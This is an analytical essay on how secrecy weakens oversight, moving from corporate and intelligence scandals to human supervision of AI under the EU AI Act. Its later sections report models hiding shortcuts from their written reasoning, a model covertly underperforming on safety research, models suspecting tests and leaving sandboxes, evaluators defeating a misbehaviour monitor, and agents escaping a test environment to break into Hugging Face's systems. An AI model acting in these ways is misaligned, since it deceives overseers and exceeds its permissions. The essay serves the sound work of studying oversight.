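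Theranos also benefited because outsiders did not share what they knew with each other. A scientist at the drug company Pfizer had examined its technology and found the company's answers evasive. Investors later received a favourable report bearing Pfizer's logo. Holmes admitted adding the logo, and said she had meant to show that the work was done in partnership with Pfizer. A call between an investor and the scientist would have exposed the problem, but neither had a reason to make it.

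Some of these compartments probably began innocently. Companies have good reasons to limit access to unfinished inventions, and the Post Office had little reason at first to introduce sub-postmasters to one another. But a barrier set up for an ordinary purpose hides fraud just as well as one designed to hide it.

### Confidentiality and the people who expose fraud

An insider who learns what is happening outside their own part of an organisation may still be unable to talk about it. Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker at Theranos, testified that she had raised the failed quality checks with managers and then resigned. In 2015 the company's lawyers sent her a letter accusing her of revealing trade secrets. She wrote to the federal laboratory regulator anyway. Its inspection found serious failings, and Theranos later voided tens of thousands of test results.

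Organisations can also use settlements to silence people. Martin Griffiths, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office held responsible for large shortfalls, took his own life in 2013. The Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in instalments and got her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to inquiry evidence reported in NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The agreement hid a case that might have helped other sub-postmasters understand their own.

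Agreements like these matter because employees uncover many of the frauds that come to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies emerged between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for finding such fraud. Journalists and industry-specific regulators accounted for 13% each.

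In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This fits the view that rewards encourage people to come forward, though the difference could have other causes, such as how easily a nurse or billing clerk can recognise a false claim.

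The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and 52% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 22% of all cases. Internal auditors found 14% and external auditors 3%.

Both sets of figures leave out frauds that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and the undetected ones may be those in which no employee knew enough or dared to speak. The ACFE sample also does not represent all fraud, because members chose whether to answer the survey and each described a single case. Still, the employees' share was around a fifth in both samples, which is striking given how different the samples are.

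Sub-postmasters complained from the start, but their complaints went to a helpline run by the Post Office, the organisation they were complaining about.

### Overseers inside the secret

A legislature can appoint a few people to inspect records that the public cannot see. American law relies on this arrangement to oversee intelligence agencies. The detention programme that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran after the attacks of September 2001 tested the arrangement severely. The agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used harsh methods, including waterboarding, on at least 39 of them.

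Members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence have access to highly classified information. But the CIA did not brief the committee's two leaders on the interrogation methods until September 2002, after it had begun using them. The two leaders could not discuss the programme with the other members, who learned of the methods in September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush told the public that the programme existed. Until then, the programme was a deep secret even to most of the people whose job was to oversee it.

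The committee later obtained more than six million pages of the agency's cables, emails and other records, and compared them with what it had heard. Its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, whose summary the Senate published in December 2014, concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The agency had justified its harsh methods by citing cases in which it said they had stopped plots or helped to catch terrorists. The committee examined the 20 examples the CIA had used most often and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the agency already had the crucial information, or the detainee had given it before the harsh treatment began.

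In its 2013 response, the CIA admitted serious failures in managing the programme and some inaccurate statements, but denied having misled anyone systematically or on purpose. It maintained that detainees who had undergone the methods had provided useful intelligence, and said nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. The committee's Republican minority also rejected many of the findings, and critics objected that the committee's staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The staff had used transcripts of earlier interviews because a criminal investigation was under way when they began.

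The lack of interviews weakens the committee's conclusions about intent more than those about accuracy, which it could check by comparing briefings with the cables. For years its members had security clearance but did not have the cables. They relied on the CIA's briefings much as the Bank of England relied on explanations from the managers of Barings, though they at least had the power to demand the originals. The committee eventually used that power. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files on a shared network during its review, and the director apologised.

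Oversight is weaker still when the overseer's own decisions are secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a special American court, heard only the government's side when it first approved the collection of records of most Americans' telephone calls in 2006. In March 2009 one of its judges, Reggie Walton, found that the government had misdescribed the programme to the court from the beginning. The National Security Agency had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion the court had set.

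The court tightened its controls, but only after the government told it of the error, and no outside lawyer could challenge its reading of the law. It published no opinion explaining why the programme was legal until 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the court's order. Two years later, a federal appeals court considered the question in public in *ACLU v. Clapper* and decided that the law had never authorised the programme.

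### Testing the case for secrecy

Secrecy can still be justified. Advisers may leave out awkward points if they expect their advice to be published. Informants can be killed if their names get out. Records about an official's conduct often contain private facts about patients, customers or bereaved families. The Horizon inquiry itself kept the names of most of those who had died by suicide out of its public evidence, with no obvious harm to anyone.

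In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court agreed that presidents need frank discussion with their advisers, but it still ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings that a criminal court needed. Ismay's report gives some support to the argument for protecting candid advice, since the duty to disclose a review was one reason for not holding one. But if the Post Office could have kept a damaging review secret, the defendants would still have gone to trial without it. Clarke's advice was frank and had the protection that lawyers' advice normally gets. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness but did not tell the people whom his evidence had helped to convict.

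The need to protect sources justified keeping much about the CIA's prisons secret, particularly the names of officers and of countries that had helped. The committee's published summary replaced these names with pseudonyms and codes and still described what had happened. The need to protect sources does not excuse inaccurate briefings to senators who were already bound to secrecy.

Holmes testified that the changes Theranos had made to other companies' machines were trade secrets, and that its lawyers had advised her to protect them. Investors needed to know that other companies had made the machines, but they did not need the details of the changes, which a company may well have a right to hide from its competitors.

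Classification rules make such distinctions difficult because they usually apply to whole documents, and officials who are unsure have good reason to classify. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that American officials were creating about 400,000 new top-secret items a year, although the label is meant for information whose release would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The commission found that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It also argued that excessive secrecy endangers real secrets, because people stop respecting a label they see on everything. It wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and to release documents after ten years unless an agency showed a continuing need to protect them.

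A ten-year limit would have come too late for most sub-postmasters, who needed the error records before their trials. Those records described software faults, and the Post Office could have blacked out any customer's name. Telling 40 branches about the bug in 2010 would not have endangered any informant or embarrassed anyone outside Fujitsu and the Post Office.

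## What a person supervising an AI system can see

Sub-postmasters had to sign off computer-produced accounts that they could not check. People who supervise AI systems can be in much the same position. A caseworker, doctor or programmer can see the system's recommendation and reject it, but often has little other information to judge it by. European law will soon require a human supervisor for many sensitive uses of AI.

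### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain uses in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. It puts duties on both the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Providers have to enable all this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

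When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This is another use of the four-eyes principle, but EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a share of the system's mistakes that an overseer should catch.

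Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

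The listed uses originally had a deadline of August 2026. Legislators postponed it partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their own deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

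Some systems may escape the duty. While the amendments were still under negotiation, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted a former negotiator who warned that hiring systems put on the market before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless substantially altered. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, keeps an exemption for older systems, but those meant for public authorities have until 2030 to comply.

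### From recommendation to approval

Suppose a city uses an AI system to check claims for housing benefit. The system reads a claimant's file, recommends suspending payments because of suspected undeclared income, and passes the case to a caseworker for approval. She has to review 160 cases in an eight-hour day, so she has three minutes for each.

| | What the caseworker sees | What she does not see |
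|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A one-page summary of the claim | The bank statements behind it, and any document the system failed to read |
| Confidence | A fraud score of 82 out of 100 | How many claimants with that score really have undeclared income |
| Reasons | "Irregular deposits" | Whether the deposits actually produced the score |
| Past errors | The vendor's figure for overall accuracy | How often the system is wrong about claims like this one |
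| Time | Three minutes | Whether this is one of the few claims that need an hour |

The caseworker could find out some of this by opening the bank statements, which might show that the deposits came from a sister repaying a loan. But that could take ten minutes, and to make up the time she would have to let two or three other claims through with little checking.

Other faults do not show in any single file. If the system flags people with foreign names more often than others, each recommendation may still look reasonable. The caseworker would need to compare hundreds of claims to notice the pattern, much as sub-postmasters needed to hear about other branches before they could suspect the software.

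Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, tested whether professionals would correct this kind of bias. About 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The city would therefore probably gain more from buying a fairer system than from asking its caseworkers to watch for unfairness. The European Commission (2025) similarly concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

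### Blame without control

Researchers had doubts about human oversight before the AI Act became law. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argued that the evidence gave little support to any of these approaches. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. Officials with real discretion tend to use it at the wrong times, rejecting good advice and accepting bad. Green worried more that having a human in the process makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the vendor and the agency blame a junior official.

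Evidence on human oversight is mixed. In one study Green cites, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green wanted to keep people in such decisions, but proposed that an agency should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the people overseeing it can do the job, and should then seek public approval. The AI Act does not go that far. But under draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a high-risk system stays high-risk however much a person is involved, so an organisation could not avoid that classification by adding a human reviewer.

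*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system received readings of the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false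 information in a control room that other people had designed.

The caseworker could end up in the same position. If she wrongly suspends a family's rent money, the log will show that she approved the suspension, but probably not that she had three minutes and a one-page summary to decide from.

### Experiments on catching an AI system's mistakes

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people miss such mistakes and what helps people catch them. In Pakistan, researchers randomly divided 44 doctors into two equal groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning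 Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they did not have to use the advice. About 70% used it anyway, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Article 14 relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias, and these doctors had good reason to be aware of it. But the trial had no group working without AI, so we cannot tell from it whether faulty advice left the doctors worse off than no advice would have.

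People may accept advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. How readily people accept AI advice varies between professions and tasks. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgement rather than the AI's advice.

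Explanations of an AI system's answers have often raised people's confidence without improving their decisions, even though a bad reason should expose a bad answer. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then saw an AI system's prediction, and then saw its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's scale but did not improve their accuracy, which ended at 48.8%.

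*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in decisions about parole. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement is a crude measure because it includes following both good and bad advice.

Some people do not read AI explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would study every explanation in detail, but its data showed otherwise.

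How well a supervisor catches an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who used AI help to report illegal online content. Their accuracy fell most when the AI's error was a near miss and least when its answer was outside the scope of the question. An overseer may therefore build a good record by catching absurd answers and still miss plausible wrong ones.

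Programmers who supervise AI agents have the same difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, which could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

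A better display may save supervisors time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

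### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed comparison of what to show an overseer. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One of the ten groups of raters worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output.

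The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest and its accuracy was only about 60%. Raters without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly, the only significant improvement in the experiment.

Quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right. When it was wrong, raters who saw the quotations still did no worse than those working alone (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing another group two opposing arguments from the assistant made no clear difference.

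A person who checks a case without seeing the AI system's verdict is more likely to make different mistakes from those the system makes, so the second check is more useful. The housing caseworker might do better reviewing the bank statements without seeing the fraud score.

The benefit did not last. When the researchers repeated the test with raters who had more practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate than they were when working alone. An organisation would need to keep testing its display as its staff improve.

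Telling overseers which cases to doubt can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors to receive ChatGPT's advice either alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other rated its advice on each case with a number and a red, amber or green light. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. Doctors who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

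The ratings came from three AI models of different families, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion on the first machine. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light might also make a doctor less likely to notice it.

### How much one reviewer can catch

Even an overseer with a perfect display can look at only so many cases. As an illustration, suppose the housing office's AI system takes 2,000 actions a day. The caseworker reviews 160 of them, chosen at random, and recognises 70% of the bad ones she reviews. The share of all bad actions that she catches is

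(160 / 2,000) × 0.70 = 0.08 × 0.70 = 5.6%.

If 20 of the day's actions are bad, she will catch about one. Better training would help little, because even if she recognised every bad action she reviewed, she would catch only 8%. Reviewing everything would take 12 or 13 caseworkers, who would still miss 30% of the bad actions.

The supervisor can catch many more bad actions if she has a way to select risky cases for review. The share she catches is *s* × *d*, where *s* is the share of all bad actions that reach her and *d* is the share of those that she recognises. With random selection, *s* is 8%, so she catches 0.08 × 0.70 = 5.6%. If a risk score put 40% of the bad actions among the 160 that she reviews, she would catch 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%, five times as many for the same number of reviews.

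Selecting actions by risk can also make it worthwhile to review fewer of them more slowly. If the riskiest 80 actions contained a third of the bad ones, and spending six minutes on each instead of three raised her recognition rate to 90%, she would catch 30% of all the bad actions. With random selection, halving the number of reviews could not help, because her recognition rate would have to double from 70% to 140% for her to catch as many bad actions as before.

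How well such a score works in practice varies. In one real example, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other sentences to people. Those other sentences made up 15% of the sample, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that they contained about 47% of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3% with this division of work, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's quotations.

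The AI was fairly confident about the remaining errors, more than half of the total, so no person looked at them. Scores based on a system's own confidence tend to have this weakness. If the housing system consistently misreads a certain kind of bank statement with high confidence, those claims will end up at the bottom of the caseworker's list, and she might catch fewer of them than if she had picked cases at random.

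Keeping some reviews random is a useful precaution and only slightly reduces the number of bad actions caught. Suppose a supervisor reviews the 120 actions with the highest risk scores each day, which contain 36% of the bad ones, and picks 40 at random from the other 1,880. She will catch about 26% of the bad actions, compared with 28% if she spent all 160 reviews on the highest scores. After 20 working days, she will have reviewed 800 actions with lower scores and found about four bad ones. The office can use that figure to estimate how many others are getting through.

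### A screening trial that divided the work successfully

A Swedish breast-screening trial used software to divide radiologists' work by risk. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which software scored their images for risk and marked suspicious areas. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

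In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists using AI software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interim results had already shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with the software, according to the news service ecancer.

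These results seem hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

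Dratsch's group measured what happens when advice is wrong, and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases, whereas the Swedish trial measured the overall result of using a real system. A system that is rarely wrong can do more good than harm even if people hardly ever catch its mistakes.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI help. A correct diagnosis became incorrect after AI help in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common.

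The Swedish researchers could tell whether the division of work had succeeded because missed cancers are usually found later. A woman whose cancer the screening missed may find a lump months afterwards, and a doctor will diagnose it regardless of the screening result. The researchers counted these cancers in both groups, so they knew roughly how many each method had missed. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and with 106,000 women there were enough cancers to compare.

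It is less certain whether women benefited. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly to cause harm. A clear fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would be better evidence that the software had found dangerous ones early. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the group screened with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

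The housing office has no equivalent of the later diagnosis. If it wrongly suspends someone's benefit and the person does not appeal, it will record a prevented fraud. It could run its own trial by having experienced staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims without seeing the system's recommendations. That would be expensive, but it would show the caseworker how often the system has been wrong.

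### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many AI models produce text, known as written reasoning or a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. An overseer can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. This is useful as long as the text reflects what the model does.

Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

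An overseer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked. As at the phone factory, the penalty reduced what the overseer could see.

Google's figures do not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training rewards whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving a shortcut out of the text avoided it. The figures also come from a single accidental run, so other models and penalties might give different results. But even the lower figure of 11.2% matters to an overseer, because it means written reasoning can leave out shortcuts without such an accident. A shortcut in the text is good evidence that the model considered one, but a text that mentions none is much weaker evidence that the model took none.

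### Poor work that looks like honest failure

A supervisor also has trouble telling whether a model has done its best. This is a form of hidden action, and OpenAI found a case in its own research. Staff had noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable.

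OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that a model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Because the tasks were matched, the gap must have come from the description, not from the tasks' difficulty. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

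OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, which is understandable because the model failed to complete most of the items under either description. A supervisor who sees one unfinished task cannot tell whether the model could have finished it. OpenAI found the pattern only by comparing many tasks, just as bias in a benefits system would be visible only across many claims.

OpenAI did not find out exactly why the model held back in the experiment. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right. The supervisor would then have known that the work had not been done. If a model underperforms covertly, a research team might abandon a good idea because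 it thinks the idea has failed.

The results also come from one model on one set of tasks. They do not show that the model underperforms on ordinary work, or that safety research in general suffers by the same amount. A company could run the same comparison on its own tasks, provided it can change a task's description without changing the work.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers test a model's behaviour before release and hope it will behave the same way afterwards. This is harder to assume if the model can recognise a test, much as Prat's fund managers knew their disclosure date in advance.

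In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real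 use harder to predict.

The improvement may be entirely real. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, just as an honest storekeeper has nothing to change before an expected stock count. The 96% figure measures only how often the possibility came up, not whether the model concluded it was in a test or would have behaved worse without that thought.

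A developer learns less from a model's good behaviour in tests if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of them, and the developer relies only on the other 40, the developer can rule out only rates above about 7% with the same confidence.

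Even those 40 tests may mislead, because a model might suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Records of the model's ordinary work would avoid the artificial setting, but most belong to the companies that build the models and to their customers.

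## What outside evaluators may see and publish at AI companies

Outsiders usually need an AI company's permission to see its records of how its models behave in ordinary use. In the autumn of 2026, several companies promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to non-public information. The value of this access depends on what the evaluators can examine and what they can publish.

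### Levels of access

Most outside researchers can only send questions to a model and read its answers, which is called *black-box access*. Companies can restrict even this. According to Stanford HAI, leading companies' terms of service have prohibited much independent safety research, so anyone who tried to get round a model's safeguards risked a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

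*White-box access* also shows the model's internal workings. An evaluator may get some kinds of access without others, and each can reveal different things.

| What the evaluator can see | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Harmful or biased answers to the questions the evaluator thinks of asking |
| The probability the model gave each word | How close the model came to answering differently |
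| Activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output | Signs that an answer is false or belongs to a different question |
| Training data and weights, the numbers set by training | What the model learned from, and possible causes of odd behaviour |
| Company records and staff | How the company uses the model, what has gone wrong and whether staff follow the safety rules |

In practice, companies offer evaluators a mixture of types of access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It used the model remotely, and OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, the model's full written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

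Evaluators with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses that tests of a model alone would miss. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour. They found several new ways to defeat it.

### What extra access is worth

Companies resist giving evaluators deeper access, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an evaluator gains from such access in three tasks. For each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

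One task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for person *x*, and *a* records which group the person belongs to, the gap is

Δ = | average of *f*(*x*) where *a* = 1 − average of *f*(*x*) where *a* = 0 |.

A hiring model that recommends 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and let a probe send each model between 4 and 100 queries to estimate its gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

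This makes sense because a fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor who compared the hiring model's recommendations for 50 men and 50 women would typically misestimate the gap by about 0.10, which is most of its size. With 5,000 of each, the typical error would be about 0.01, and examining the model's internals would add little.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. For example, an auditor might ask how a lender's model treats a particular applicant, and the lender might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models. They scored the probe by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

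A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries, because "approve" looks the same whichever applicant receives it. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The layer of activations nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average probe scored about 0.69, well short of perfect. A dishonest developer could also forge the activations, though forging several consistent layers is harder than changing one answer.

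In the remaining task, the probe had to detect whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some replies followed an instruction to deceive, which the probe's input did not include. One layer of activations raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. A probe with the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

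The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Probes for two of the models did no better than chance on this test, and more access to the model made the results slightly worse. The extra information may have led the probes to rely on features specific to the lies in their training data. Since a real evaluator may not have examples of the lies that matter most, the lower score is probably a better guide to how the probes would perform in practice.

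Two of the tasks used tiny models, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the exact figures may not carry over to an audit of a commercial system. Still, the results suggest that if a company refuses to reveal activations, a fairness auditor could bargain for more queries instead. But no number of extra queries would help an auditor who suspects the company is sending back false answers.

Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, but an earlier exercise suggests that such access can be valuable. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever the scoring system used in training seemed likely to reward, even when users would not want it. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the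 objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

Only one team had the lowest level of access, so skill or luck may explain part of the difference. The researchers had also taught the model its objective partly through documents in the training data, which the teams with more access could search. If a fault arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

### Six days at OpenAI

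In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for its models.

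The evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

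OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine the earlier or later activity.

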